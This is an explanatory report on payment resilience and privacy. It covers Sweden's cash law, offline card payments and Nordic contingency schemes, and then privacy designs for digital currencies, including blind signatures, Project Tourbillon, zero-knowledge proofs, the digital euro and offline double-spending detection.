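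The cap would have little effect on ordinary shoppers. The Riksbank estimates that under 1 per cent of card payments in shops exceed SEK 10,000, and that the share for cash is probably much lower. The cap would not affect a household that keeps the recommended SEK 1,000 per adult. In a long outage, it could prevent someone who cannot pay by card from buying an expensive item such as a generator. The government could avoid this by suspending the cap in a declared emergency.

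### Norway, Australia and New York

Other places have passed similar laws, and the main differences are in which sellers they cover and whether anyone enforces them.

| Place | In force since | Who must accept cash | Limit | Penalties for sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 1 July 2026 | Food shops and pharmacies with a staffed till | SEK 5,920 and 25 coins | None |
| Norway | 1 October 2024 | Most businesses that sell to consumers at staffed premises | NOK 20,000 | Fines possible |
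| Australia | 1 January 2026 | Grocery and fuel retailers, except most small firms | A$500 | Fines possible |
| New York State | 21 March 2026 | Most shops and food stores | No duty to take notes above $20 | Up to $1,000, then $1,500 for each further breach |

Norway's law is the widest, and Sweden's could become similar if the Riksdag extended it. But a right to pay in cash does not keep people using cash. Norwegian consumers had a general right to pay in cash long before the 2024 amendment strengthened it, yet only 2 per cent used cash for their latest purchase in a shop.

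Unlike Sweden's, Australia's list of essentials includes fuel and leaves out pharmacies. The duty to accept cash applies only between 7 a.m. and 9 p.m., which limits the risk to staff at night. Most businesses with a turnover below A$10 million are exempt, so small independent shops avoid the cost that worries Swedish grocers.

New York's lawmakers acted mainly to help people without bank accounts or digital tools. Shops there may not charge cash customers more, according to Retail Insight Network, and some can comply with the law by installing a machine that turns cash into a prepaid card. These machines let people without bank accounts pay at cashless shops, but in a power cut they would stop working along with the card terminals.

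## How card payments work without a connection

Sweden's cash law helps people who carry cash, but most Swedes pay by card. Since 1 July 2026 a separate agreement has let them buy food, medicine and fuel by card when data connections are down. These offline payments rely on the chip in the card, which can approve a purchase on the issuer's behalf. The card industry developed these chips in the 1990s, partly because internet connections were poor in some parts of the world, according to Kjemtrup's *Offline card payments as a payment contingency measure* (2023), an analysis for Denmark's central bank.

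### How the chip approves a purchase

The Riksbank and the Danish Payments Council's *Status of the card payment contingency measure in Denmark* (2024) describe much the same sequence:

1. The customer inserts the card into the terminal and types the PIN. The chip compares it with a copy of the PIN that it holds, so the bank doesn't have to be reachable.
2. The terminal tries to get online authorisation. If the connection works, the issuer approves or declines as usual.
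3. If the connection fails, the terminal compares the purchase with the shop's floor limit and rejects anything larger.
4. The chip adds the purchase to a running total of what it has approved offline. If the new total is above the card's offline limit, the chip declines. Some issuers also cap the number of payments.
5. If the chip approves, it signs the purchase by computing a short code from the amount, the date and other details with a secret key. The issuer can later use its own copy of the key to confirm that the card was genuine and that nobody has changed the amount.
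6. The terminal stores the record and the customer leaves with the goods. Once the connection returns, the terminal sends its records to the acquirer, and the payments clear and settle like any others.

The floor limit is set in the shop's terminal and applies to each purchase separately, while the offline limit is set in the card and applies to the running total of its offline purchases at all shops. That total returns to zero only when the card itself gets an online authorisation, so a card that gets none between two outages starts the second with its total from the first.

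Some shops instead use deferred authorisation, which does not need the chip's approval. The terminal stores the payment and sends it to the issuer for authorisation after the connection returns. Airlines have long sold drinks on board this way. Deferred authorisation works with any card and with phones, but the issuer can decline the payment after the customer has left.

Shops need neither method when only the card issuer's computers have failed, because the card system can approve purchases on the issuer's behalf, up to set amounts. The industry calls this stand-in processing.

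### What the Swedish parties agreed

The Riksbank began the work in autumn 2024. Its goal was that adults should be able to buy essential goods by card through a disruption of up to seven days. The Riksbank's *Increased possibilities to make offline card payments in Sweden* (2025), dated 3 October 2025, sets out what each group took on:

| Party | Undertaking |
|---|---|
| Card issuers | Give new cards an offline limit that covers at least a week of a household's essential purchases, and update or replace older cards with lower limits |
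| Visa and Mastercard | Allow a floor limit of at least SEK 2,000 in shops selling essential goods, by 1 February 2026 |
| Acquirers | Put the new rules into shops' terminals by 1 July 2026 |
| Retailers | Set terminals to try for online authorisation first, guard against misuse, and have room to store seven days of offline payments |
| The Riksbank | Coordinate the work and follow up on it |

The Riksbank committed itself to its part, but the issuers, networks, acquirers and retailers agreed only to "strive to" do these things. The networks chose SEK 2,000 to match the €200 that several other European countries use. The networks decide which shops qualify by the category code they give each merchant, so a shop that sells some food under a different code might not qualify.

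Six banks, four acquirers and representatives of grocers, pharmacies and fuel companies took part in the agreement from the start. ICA Banken has since joined as a seventh issuer, according to the Riksbank's *Offline card payments* (2026). On the day the agreement took effect, ICA Banken (2026) said it had made sure that offline payments worked in every ICA shop and at the pharmacy chain Apotek Hjärtat. This is the company's own account of its preparations, and a real outage would also test whether customers had their cards with them and remembered their PINs.

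### One family's week offline

Each issuer settles its offline limit privately with the Riksbank, and cardholders generally don't know theirs. Kjemtrup explains that banks keep such limits quiet for competitive reasons and to discourage abuse. Suppose, then, that a card has an offline limit of SEK 3,000. A family with two teenagers spends about SEK 2,900 a week on food, going by Swedbank's monthly figure, and might spend another SEK 800 on fuel and medicine. If the connection fails on Monday morning and one parent does all the shopping, the week could go like this:

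| Day | Purchase | Amount (SEK) | Running total on the chip (SEK) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Groceries | 1,100 | 1,100 | Approved |
| Tuesday | Medicine | 200 | 1,300 | Approved |
| Wednesday | Petrol | 600 | 1,900 | Approved |
| Thursday | Groceries | 900 | 2,800 | Approved |
| Saturday | Groceries | 900 | Would be 3,700 | Declined |

On Saturday the parent could buy SEK 200 worth of food or send the other parent, whose card still has its full SEK 3,000. Two such cards would cover this spending for about eleven days. The floor limit matters less here, because it would stop only a single purchase of more than SEK 2,000, which the family could split over two days.

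In Denmark, how long a household can pay offline depends heavily on its card. Kjemtrup estimates that a family of two adults and two children spends about DKK 250 a day on food, medicine and fuel. In 2024 most Danish Mastercards that worked offline had a total limit of either DKK 1,500 or DKK 3,000, enough for six or twelve days. Dankort, Denmark's own debit card, had a limit of DKK 20,000, enough for eighty days. Kjemtrup concludes that one card covers most Danes' basic spending for about ten days. A card would easily last that long for a person living alone, who spends about DKK 100 a day, but a family with one low-limit card would run out sooner.

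### What an empty account could cost the issuer

The chip has no access to the customer's bank balance. If the family above had nothing in its account, the chip would still approve the first SEK 2,800 of purchases. The shops would get their money because each purchase was within the limits, and the family would owe the bank SEK 2,800. The bank loses money only if the family never repays it, and it can lose at most the offline limit on each card.

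Swedes spend about SEK 9.7 billion on necessities in a week. If they bought all of them with offline cards, 3 per cent of the spending came from empty accounts, and the banks never recovered a third of that, the banks would lose about SEK 97 million by a rough estimate, or 1 per cent of the week's purchases. In a worse case, 2 per cent of adults, about 168,000 people, would each spend SEK 3,000 they don't have and never repay any of it. The banks would then lose about SEK 500 million.

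Data from Nets, a large Nordic payment company, indicate that only a very small share of offline card payments end in a loss, according to the Danish Payments Council. However, most outages are short and come without warning. In a week-long outage, people would learn that nobody was checking balances, and some would take advantage of it. If the outage ran past payday, many honest customers would also have empty accounts. Offline approval would then act as a short loan, letting households buy food even after their cash had run out.

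### Who and what it leaves out

The Swedish arrangement works only with a physical card and PIN. Contactless payments and cards stored in phones don't work, though more and more Swedes pay by phone. People who always pay by phone may have left their card at home or forgotten the PIN, and may not be able to look it up in a banking app while the internet is down.

Paying by phone may also leave an older card with outdated settings. Issuers can raise the limit on an existing card by "scripting", sending new settings to the chip while the card is in contact with the bank. A card that its owner never puts into a terminal won't receive them. The bank can replace the card instead, but each issuer agrees its own timetable with the Riksbank.

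An offline purchase can take an account below zero, so banks issue cards that work only online to customers who cannot have an overdraft. Most of these customers are under 18. They get a card with an offline limit when the card they hold at 18 expires, so some will still have an online-only card at 19 or 20. Adults whom the bank does not trust with an overdraft also get online-only cards, and they may be among the people with the least cash in reserve.

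The Riksbank says offline card payments may be available "to a limited extent" to customers of banks outside the agreement. The agreement excludes unstaffed petrol stations, which are sometimes the only ones in remote areas.

Shops can run out of space to store offline payments. In 2024 the terminals in Danish supermarkets and pharmacies could each hold around 1,000, and some supermarkets had room for less than three days' worth. A shop with five such terminals and 2,000 card payments a day would fill them in two and a half days. Swedish retailers committed to having space for seven days, which would be 14,000 payments in that shop. The shop also receives no money for these sales until the terminals reconnect, though it may have to pay suppliers in the meantime. If a terminal broke before then, the shop could lose its record of what customers owed.

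Offline card payments also need electricity. Norges Bank, Norway's central bank, warns in *Preparedness for making payments at points of sale* that batteries can run backup tills and terminals only for a limited time. Kjemtrup argues that cash is no more robust than an offline card because, without power, Denmark's largest supermarket chains would close or shorten their hours, and customers could not buy anything with either. Half of Danes carry less than DKK 100 in cash or none at all, whereas nearly all have a card.

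This argument is persuasive when data connections fail in a country where few people carry cash. It is weaker in a power cut, because a small shop can still sell bread for coins by daylight after its card terminal's battery runs out. Cash also has no preset bank limit, and teenagers can use it.

### How Denmark, Norway and Iceland do it

| Country | Method | Limits | Phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Approval by the chip | At least SEK 2,000 per purchase and a week's essentials per card, for up to seven days | No |
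| Denmark | Deferred authorisation in most large grocery chains and in pharmacies; approval by the chip in many other shops | At least seven days with deferred authorisation; DKK 20,000 per Dankort with the chip | Yes, with deferred authorisation |
| Norway | Backup system of the national card network, BankAxept | Seven days for essential goods, six hours elsewhere; the bank must approve purchases above NOK 2,500 | No, but proposed |
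| Iceland | Approval by the chip | At least ISK 50,000 (roughly €350) per card | No, but planned |

Denmark has gone furthest in extending offline payments to phones, which now account for one in three shop payments there. In 2024 Visa's rules barred chip approval in nearly all Danish shops, so the Danish Payments Council turned to deferred authorisation. Visa has since allowed chip approval in some types of shop, including supermarkets, pharmacies and petrol stations, according to Danmarks Nationalbank's *Be prepared* (2025).

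By spring 2026, adults with a Danish card could pay offline for at least a week in most national supermarket chains, by card or phone. The Danish Payments Council's current *Status of the card payment contingency measure in Denmark* expected all pharmacies to follow by the end of September. The drawback is that the shop bears the loss if the customer's account turns out to be empty, as Danmarks Nationalbank's *Questions regarding payment recommendations for citizens and businesses* explains. It suggests that shops cap deferred payments or stop selling certain goods during an outage.

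A network error at Nets tested the Danish scheme on 21 May 2026, stopping card payments from about 9 a.m. until 2 p.m., mainly in Denmark and Sweden. Nets' *Operational incident triggered by network issue* reports that deferred authorisation worked as intended and softened the effects, especially in supermarkets. Danmarks Nationalbank's *Danes are paying more digitally* (2026) says that many grocery customers did not notice the outage. Transfers by phone rose sharply that day, so many customers elsewhere did notice. Neither organisation says how many payments the terminals stored, and both helped to set up the scheme. The outage is still good evidence that an offline system can handle ordinary shopping for five hours without customers having to do anything differently.

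When the connection returned after a few hours, the backlog of transactions overloaded Nets' system and locked it, and staff had to restart the whole system. A seven-day national outage would leave a far larger backlog in shops' terminals, and the companies would need to let it through gradually.

Since 2021, Norway has had a scheme that lets some shops take offline card payments for up to a week, longer than its neighbours' schemes. It covers only BankAxept, the national network, whose rules Norwegian banks control. A shop whose terminal is offline is guaranteed payment for six hours, and food, pharmacy and fuel chains can sign up for a seven-day version. According to BankAxept, customers confirm payments with a PIN, or with a signature and proof of identity, and the issuing bank must manually authorise purchases above NOK 2,500. This could be difficult if the telephones are also down.

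A working group for the Norwegian finance ministry has proposed making the extended version last four weeks and adding phones and unstaffed fuel pumps (Finansdepartementet, *Forslag til tiltak for å styrke beredskapen i betalingssystemet*, 2025). All BankAxept cards were due to support offline PINs from 2026, so staff would no longer have to check signatures. The group acknowledged that four weeks would increase the risk for banks and that somebody has to decide who bears it. It suggested spending limits in the cards. An earlier government committee thought the state could bear part of the risk in a long failure.

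Work on the proposals is under way, according to Norges Bank's *Financial infrastructure 2026* (2026). Meanwhile, the share of card payments at Norwegian terminals that go through BankAxept, the network with the backup, fell from 74 to 70 per cent between 2024 and 2025, largely because phone payments rose rapidly. Many Norwegian cards combine BankAxept with Visa, so people who pay by phone can still use the backup if they carry one of these cards.

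The consultancy Menon Economics (2024) estimated that Norwegians would lose NOK 70 million to NOK 160 million a year in interest if they held enough extra cash to get the same protection as offline card payments provide. The comparison favours cards because it assumes an emergency in which shops have power and terminals work.

Iceland's scheme is much like Sweden's and began at about the same time. Issuers may set limits above ISK 50,000 and allow purchases other than food, fuel and medicine. Icelanders with older cards have to activate the offline function before the connection fails by making one purchase with the chip and PIN, according to the Central Bank of Iceland's *Offline card payments* (2026). Because the amount is published, unlike Sweden's private limits, a household can work out how long its cards will last in an outage.

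### Offline Swish

Swish still needs a connection. In March 2026 the Riksbank announced in *The possibility to pay offline should be extended* that it would explore an offline version with Swish and the banks that own it. The Riksbank calls this work a priority and says an offline Swish would strengthen Sweden's sovereignty over its payments. Offline cards use the rules of Visa and Mastercard, two American companies, whereas Swedish banks could set the terms for Swish. In July the Riksbank said the project would study during 2026 whether an offline Swish was feasible.

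Offline payments are harder to support with Swish than with cards. A card purchase can settle days later, and the industry already has rules for who bears any loss in the meantime. Swish relies on BankID approval and instant settlement, neither of which works offline. One option is for Swish and its banks to let shops accept a promise of payment, but they would then have to decide how to verify the payer through the phone, how much can be spent offline and who pays if the account is empty. The alternative is to store money on the phone in a secure element, a tamper-resistant chip.

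### What the issuer still sees and controls

Offline card payments work when systems are down, as long as the shop has power and the card is below its limit, but they are no more private than ordinary card payments. The terminal records the same card number, shop, time and amount, and sends them later.

Banks and card networks cannot block a card while the systems are down, Kjemtrup notes, so a thief who has the PIN, or a customer whose account the bank has just closed, could keep buying until the chip reached its offline limit. This risk is limited to outages because the terminal always tries for online authorisation first. When the connection is working, the issuer can decline a cancelled card at its next purchase.

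Deferred authorisation gives the issuer more power than chip approval does, because the issuer can decline the stored payment days later. By then the customer has eaten the food, and the shop has to absorb the loss or find the customer.

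## How a digital currency can hide who pays whom

An offline card payment only delays the issuer's record of a purchase. A central bank that issues a CBDC can choose a different arrangement, because it helps decide what the system records. The main designs differ in what each party learns when a customer pays in a shop:

| Design | Customer's bank or provider | Shop's bank or provider | Central bank | Shop |
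|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudonymous accounts | The customer's name and every payment | The shop's name and every payment it receives | Every payment, under account numbers instead of names | The payment, but not necessarily the name |
| Blind-signed coins | Who withdrew money, how much and when | The shop's income, but not who paid | Coins issued and coins redeemed, with no link between them | The payment, but not the name |
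| Zero-knowledge proofs | Who moved money in and out of the system | Depends on the rules | Proof that each payment obeys the rules | The payment, but not the name |

None of these designs can hide a customer from a shop's cameras or from its loyalty scheme.

Pseudonymous accounts are the simplest of the three designs and are still a form of account money. The central bank might know that account 48213 paid €23.40, while only the customer's provider knows that the account belongs to Anna. The other two designs use mathematics to limit what the records can reveal.

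### Signing a coin without seeing it

The cryptographer David Chaum proposed blind signatures in 1982. BIS's *Project Tourbillon* (2023) compares them to a notary who embosses a document through a sealed envelope. The owner removes the envelope and has a stamped document whose serial number nobody else has seen.

The usual version uses RSA, a common system for digital signatures. The bank multiplies two secret prime numbers, p and q, to get n. It publishes n and a number e, and keeps secret a number d, chosen so that e × d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1). Raising a number to the power d then undoes raising it to the power e, provided one keeps only the remainder after dividing by n, written "mod n".

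1. The customer's app picks a random coin number, m, and a random blinding factor, r.
2. It computes m′ = m × rᵉ mod n and sends only m′ to the bank.
3. The bank takes the money from the customer's account and signs: s′ = (m′)ᵈ mod n. This equals mᵈ × r mod n, because the power d turns rᵉ back into r.
4. The app divides by r and gets s = mᵈ mod n, which is the bank's signature on m.
5. Anyone can check the coin by confirming that sᵉ mod n = m.

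If p = 3 and q = 11, then n = 33. With e = 3, the bank can use d = 7, because 3 × 7 = 21 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20. If the coin number is 5 and the blinding factor is 2, the app computes 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves 7 when divided by 33, and sends 7 to the bank. The bank computes 7⁷ = 823,543, which leaves 28 when divided by 33, and returns 28. The app divides 28 by 2 to get the signature, 14. When the customer spends the coin, the check computes 14³ = 2,744, which leaves the coin number, 5, when divided by 33, so the coin is valid.

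The bank saw 7 and 28 at the withdrawal, and 5 and 14 at the payment. It cannot link the two pairs, because a coin numbered 13 with a blinding factor of 4 would also have produced 7 (13 × 4³ = 832, which leaves a remainder of 7). Every usable coin number has some blinding factor that gives the same result, so the bank could not work out which coin the customer withdrew even with unlimited computing power.

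If the bank signed serial numbers directly, a forger could pick a signature, say 2, compute 2³ = 8 and present 8 as a genuine coin. In practice, the bank therefore signs a hash of the serial number, a scrambled version that nobody can reverse, so the forger would have to find a serial number that scrambles to 8. The bank also can't read what it signs, so it can't check a value written on the coin and instead uses a separate key for each denomination.

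Blind signatures do not prevent double-spending, so the bank keeps a list of spent coins and has to be reachable during each payment to check it.

### GNU Taler and Project Tourbillon

GNU Taler, a free-software payment system, uses blind signatures for payments in ordinary currencies. A customer withdraws coins from an operator and spends them at a shop, which must deposit them with the operator to receive money in its bank account. These deposits let a tax authority check the shop's income without revealing who the customers were.

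If a customer pays €6 with a €10 digital coin and later spends the other €4 from the same coin, the operator can tell that one person made both purchases. Taler therefore gives change by letting the customer's app swap the unspent part for new blind-signed coins. A customer could abuse the swap to pass money secretly to someone else, so the app has to prepare three sets of new coins. The operator inspects two at random and signs the third. A customer who rigs one set succeeds one time in three and otherwise loses the money.

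Project Tourbillon, which the BIS ran with the Swiss National Bank, applied similar ideas to a CBDC. One of its two prototypes, eCash 1.0, follows a 2021 paper by Chaum, Taler developer Christian Grothoff and Thomas Moser. If a customer withdraws 15 units, the app creates coins worth 1, 2, 4 and 8, which can make any whole amount up to 15, and blinds them. The customer's bank debits the account, and the central bank signs each coin with the key for its value.

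To pay 10, the customer scans the shop's QR code, and the app sends the coins worth 2 and 8 to the shop's bank. That bank forwards them to the central bank, which checks the signatures and the list of spent coins before crediting the shop's bank. The customer still has coins worth 1 and 4, which cannot make 2 or 3, so the app exchanges the 4 for a 2 and two 1s.

A shop that receives a Tourbillon coin must redeem it and cannot spend it again as it could a banknote. This stops double-spending and also reveals the shop's income to its bank. The customer's bank can refuse a withdrawal, but afterwards neither it nor the central bank can identify that customer's coins to block them. Tourbillon therefore hides payers and protects them from blocked payments nearly as well as cash does. However, it fails in an outage because every payment needs a response from the shop's bank and the central bank.

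### What the Tourbillon tests found

eCash 1.0 is vulnerable to counterfeiting. The central bank keeps a list of spent coins but not of the coins it has issued. If thieves stole the bank's signing key, they could make coins that looked genuine, and the bank might notice only when redemptions became suspiciously large.

The second prototype, eCash 2.0, keeps a list of unspent coins instead. A forged coin is not on the list, and the central bank always knows how many coins are outstanding. But adding a coin to the list at withdrawal could reveal who owns it. The app therefore sends the hashed coin through a mix network, in which five computers in turn shuffle a batch of coins from many customers. The order stays hidden as long as one of the five is honest. Still, an attacker who combined the records of withdrawals and payments might statistically link some withdrawals to payments, for example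 when few people had withdrawn money.

The BIS tested both prototypes in its own cloud with four fictional banks, using a load modelled on Swiss retail payments. It also replaced RSA with a signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers, which could one day break RSA:

| | eCash 1.0 | eCash 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Payments a second with RSA | 2,452 | 2,269 |
| Payments a second with quantum-safe signatures | 11 | 20 |
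| Slowdown | About 223 times | About 113 times |

With RSA, the first version of the software handled about 250 payments a second. Rewriting the code and adding more powerful computers raised that roughly tenfold and cut the central bank's average response time from about 40 seconds to 5 milliseconds. A payment took about a second from start to finish. A country of ten million people who each paid twice a day would need about 230 payments a second on average and several times that at busy hours, so the improved RSA software could probably handle the load. For comparison, Visa averages about 8,200 payments a second worldwide.

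The quantum-safe versions took more than five seconds per payment. At 11 payments a second, eCash 1.0 would handle fewer than a million a day. The quantum-safe versions could also process only one coin at a time and could not exchange coins to make change. The BIS expects that fixing these limits would improve withdrawals only by a factor of about four.

A quantum computer could forge coins in the eCash 1.0 prototype, but it could not identify past payers, because the blinding hides them no matter how much computing power is used. In the eCash 2.0 prototype, the list of unspent coins makes forgery much harder, but a quantum computer could break the encryption of the mix network and expose payers.

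The prototypes covered only purchases from shops, leaving out payments between individuals and most cases where something goes wrong. In eCash 1.0, a dishonest shop could claim that a payment had never arrived, and the customer would struggle to prove otherwise.

### Proving that a payment obeys the rules

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Zcash, a cryptocurrency launched in 2016, uses such proofs for payments that hide the payer, the payee and the amount. The payer proves ownership of an entry on a public list without showing which one, and publishes a tag computed from that entry. Spending the same entry again would produce the same tag, so the system would reject the payment.

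The amounts can stay hidden too. One method seals an amount v with a random number r by computing 2ᵛ × 3ʳ mod 23. Suppose a payer has 7 units, sealed with r = 4, which gives 18. The payer sends 5 units, sealed with r = 1, which gives 4, and keeps 2 units, sealed with r = 3, which gives 16. Anyone can multiply 4 by 16 to get 64, which leaves a remainder of 18 when divided by 23. This matches the original sealed value, so the payer has not created money, although the checker has seen none of the amounts.

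Real systems use far larger numbers, because with numbers this small anyone could find the amounts by trying every possibility. They also need a proof that no amount is negative. Otherwise a payer with 7 units could send 12 and keep −5.

The same technique could enforce rules that blind signatures handle badly. A customer could prove that a new balance was below €3,000, or that this month's payments were under a limit, without disclosing either figure. A designer could also choose whether to hide the payee. This flexibility requires more computing and a much more complicated program, where mistakes can be hard to detect. In 2018 a Zcash cryptographer found a flaw that would have let someone secretly create unlimited coins. The developers fixed it and found no sign that anyone had used it, but the hidden amounts made it hard to be certain.

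Central banks have studied such methods more than they have used them. Jeff Nijsse and Andrea Pinto (2026) reviewed 20 CBDCs in *Central Bank Digital Currencies: Where is the Privacy, Technology, and Anonymity?* and found that strong privacy features appeared in proposals but were dropped before launch. They attribute this to regulators' demand to see payments, the extra computing required, disputes over who bears losses, and institutions' own incentives. China's e-CNY has what its central bank calls managed anonymity, in which the authorities decide how much to hide.

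### The online digital euro

The offline part of the ECB's planned digital euro would store money on a device and leave no central record of each payment. The separate online part would use pseudonymous accounts. In the online system described in *Digital Euro* (Cannataci, Fehrensen and colleagues, 2026), a customer opens an account with a bank or another payment provider, which verifies the customer's identity and sees every online payment. The ECB settles the payments and keeps a central database of balances, with identifiers in place of names.

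The ECB would limit how many digital euros each person can hold, so that people don't move too much money out of their bank accounts. The limit under discussion is about €3,000. If someone with €2,900 received €250, the extra €150 would go automatically to a linked bank account. If someone with €40 bought something for €60, the missing €20 would come from the bank account.

Limiting how much digital currency each person may hold makes privacy harder to protect, because the system must recognise when accounts with different providers belong to the same person. The European Parliament's *Report on the proposal for a regulation* (2026) provides for a single access point that holds users' identifiers and their limits. Cash needs nothing like this, because nobody limits how many banknotes a person may have.

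The ECB says it "would not be able to directly link" payments to particular people. Cannataci and colleagues object to the word "directly" because payments could still be linked indirectly. Suppose the database shows that account 48213 paid €23.40 in a café in Ghent at 8.12 on a Tuesday, and a receipt or a witness places Anna there at that moment. Anyone with access to the database and this evidence knows that the account is hers. Because all her payments carry the same identifier, they can also see the rest of her history, including her rent, pharmacy purchases and donations.

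In 2015 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied three months of card records for 1.1 million people, with names removed, and reported in *Science* that the place and day of four purchases were enough to single out 90 per cent of them. The digital euro's identifiers could also last a long time. The negotiating text of the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, gives each account a unique access number that stays the same when the customer moves to another provider.

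Cannataci and colleagues also argue that the online digital euro would be worse for privacy than today's payments, whose records are spread across thousands of organisations. They say a single database would attract hackers and make mass surveillance easier. This comparison is less convincing than the argument about linking, because Visa and Mastercard already process most in-store payments in Sweden, so those records are already concentrated. The paper's comparison of payment systems favours GNU Taler, which one of its authors, Özgür Kesim, has worked on.

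The ECB's answer is to separate the data. Providers know users' names, the central bank has the payment records, and the law would forbid the central bank to identify users. At a conference in Lisbon in November 2026, an ECB official dismissed fears that the digital euro threatens privacy, according to Euronews' *ECB says Lagarde's exit will not delay the digital euro* (2026). Separating the data is a reasonable safeguard against staff looking up individuals. However, someone who already knows about one payment could still identify the user, and the ECB's claim about direct links does not rule this out.

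### Legal promises and mathematics

The digital euro's online design creates records linking payers to purchases and relies on the law to restrict their use. A later parliament could change the law and open up existing records, a court could order access to them, or a thief could steal them. With blind signatures, no such record is created, so there is nothing to hand over or steal.

Cryptography protects customers' privacy only if their apps work as they should, so customers have to trust whoever wrote the app. The BIS warns that international rules against money laundering may require banks to pass on the payer's details with each payment, which could rule out Tourbillon's design. Governments worry that criminals would use anonymous digital money, and they have more reason to worry than with cash because a payer can send it across a continent in seconds.

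In Tourbillon, customers identify themselves when they open an account, and shops' income stays visible. Cannataci and colleagues argue that such a system would serve the fight against crime equally well. That is plausible for catching shops that evade tax and drug dealers who need to bank their takings. It is less plausible for investigations that start from the buyer, because the police could no longer look up what a suspect had bought.

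### Hiding only small payments

Some politicians want a compromise that hides small payments and leaves large ones visible. Martin Schirdewan, a Left member of the European Parliament, called for a privacy threshold that would give small online payments as much anonymity as possible. Ströbele Romero and Pitz (2026) report in *Das sind die strittigen Fragen beim Digitalen Euro* that members from across the political spectrum proposed similar amendments.

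If the only rule were to hide payments below €50, someone could hide a €400 purchase by paying €40 ten times. The rule therefore also needs a limit on the total, perhaps €300 a month. If the provider tracks that total by recording each payment, it sees what the rule was supposed to hide. Instead, a secure element on the customer's phone could keep the running total, or the customer could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the total was still below the limit.

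The ECB and the euro area's national central banks tried another approach in a 2019 experiment called EUROchain. An anti-money-laundering authority regularly gave every user the same number of "anonymity vouchers", which they could not pass on to others. Spending a voucher kept a small part of a payment hidden from the authority, and once the vouchers ran out, the authority checked further payments. Because the number of vouchers limited how much could be hidden, the authority did not need to count anyone's spending. The user's payment provider could still see the payments.

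China's e-CNY offers partial anonymity. People can open a basic wallet with just a phone number, but they can hold and spend less with it than with a fully verified one. Since Chinese phone numbers are registered to real names, the authorities could still trace the user.

The Parliament's committee did not include a threshold in its aims for the online digital euro. It asks the European Commission only to assess whether lighter anti-money-laundering rules could apply to low-value online payments.

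### The law in late 2026

The European Commission proposed the digital euro law in June 2023. On 19 December 2025, the Council adopted a negotiating position that included both online and offline versions of the currency. Reuters' *EU Council backs digital euro with both online and offline functionality* (2025) contrasts this with the view of Fernando Navarrete, the member steering the law through the Parliament, who wanted an offline-only currency to protect privacy and resilience. He later stopped opposing an online version, and the Parliament adopted a position that included both versions on 9 July 2026.

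The two institutions agree on the main point, which is that the central banks should not be able to identify users. They differ over the details, according to Freshfields' *Europe's digital euro heads to last stage of negotiations* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two texts:

| Subject | Council | Parliament |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | Specific lists of what providers and central banks may process | More emphasis on general EU privacy law, and different technical safeguards |
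| Checking that offline money is genuine | Detailed rules | A different approach to the safeguards |
| Who sets the ceiling on holdings | The governments, on the ECB's recommendation | The Commission, after a recommendation from the ECB |

The report that the Parliament's committee sent to the July vote contains the firmer promise, that the ECB should "in no circumstance" have access to data that identify a natural person. The Council's text instead requires "state-of-the-art" measures to prevent identification through the ECB's app or its fraud checks. Neither text requires a particular technology, such as blind signatures or zero-knowledge proofs. Negotiators could therefore strengthen the legal promise considerably without changing what the central database contains.

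Talks between the institutions were due to start on 13 July 2026. In November they were still negotiating and had pledged to agree the law by the end of the year. The ECB published its *Digital euro progress report* (2026) on 2 December. According to The Brussels Times' *EU edges closer to digital euro with 2027 pilot plans revealed* (2026), a pilot with 36 payment providers will start in the second half of 2027, and the first users will be staff of the ECB and 19 national central banks. The ECB hopes to be ready to issue the currency in 2029.

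## Digital money that passes between devices offline

The online digital euro would need a connection to the ECB's central database for every payment. The offline version would keep money on a phone or card, and two people could exchange it by holding their devices together. Banknotes also pass directly between people, which is safe because they are hard to copy, but digital money is data, and anyone who can read data can copy it perfectly.

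### Five euros in two places

Suppose Anna's phone holds a €5 digital coin, numbered 7001 and digitally signed by the central bank. She uses it to buy coffee from Ben at a market with no mobile coverage. Ben's phone already has the public key for checking the central bank's signatures, so it confirms that the coin is genuine. Ben then uses the coin to buy bread from Clara, whose phone makes the same check. In the evening Clara reconnects and pays the coin into a bank account, and the central bank marks number 7001 as spent.

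Ben could spend the coin before anyone reconnected, which makes this a transferable offline payment. Guiraud, Tundis and Winstel, who work on the digital euro at the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, set a strict test for transferability in *Perspectives on Objectives and Design Principles in Offline Payments* (2026). Under this test, Clara should be as certain as Ben was that the money is good, even though it has already changed hands.

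Now suppose Anna has tampered with her phone and kept a copy of the coin. Twenty minutes after paying Ben, she buys flowers from Dan with the copy. Dan's phone accepts it because the signature is genuine. That evening Dan deposits the coin first and receives €5. When Clara deposits a coin with the same number an hour later, the central bank rejects it, even though she has never met Anna and her phone made every check it could.

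In an online system, the central bank's list of spent coins would have stopped Anna from spending the same coin again at the flower stall. Guiraud and colleagues call double-spending a structural risk of transferable offline money, because neither seller can check that list during the sale. Better signatures would not help, since both copies of the coin have a valid signature. The fraud is usually discovered when the devices reconnect, so the cheat has to spend the copies before then.

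### Exposing the cheat afterwards

In 1988 the cryptographers David Chaum, Amos Fiat and Moni Naor published a method that identifies people who spend a digital coin twice and keeps everyone else anonymous. The coin contains the customer's identity, split up so that one payment doesn't reveal it but a second payment with the same coin almost always does.

In a simplified version, Anna's customer number is 37. The app picks a random number, say 82, and finds the number that brings the total to 37, ignoring the hundreds. That number is 55, because 82 + 55 = 137. Either half alone is only a random number. The app makes 20 pairs like this and seals them into the coin, so Anna can open any half later but cannot change it.

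When Anna pays Ben, Ben's device chooses one half of each pair at random and Anna's app has to open those halves, so Ben sees 20 random numbers. If Anna spends the same coin again with Dan, his device makes its own random choices. The two sets of choices would match on all 20 pairs only about once in a million (2²⁰) times. Otherwise, when both sellers deposit the coin, the central bank has both halves of at least one pair and can add them to get 37.

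Anna might try to seal in a false number, so the bank asks for 40 pairs, opens 20 at random and adds its blind signature to the rest. To be sure of escaping, Anna would need all 20 opened pairs to be honest and all 20 remaining pairs to be false, and the chance of that is about 1 in 138 billion.

In the 1988 scheme a seller has to take the coin to the bank. Later cryptographers designed coins that people can pass on, but each holder has to add information so that the bank can identify anyone who cheats. Each transfer therefore adds data to the coin, and Guiraud and colleagues report that this growth is inevitable. If each transfer added 500 bytes, a coin would carry 20 kilobytes of added data after 40 transfers, and one purchase might need several coins. The researchers also note that no design can fully stop people from recognising a coin they once owned.

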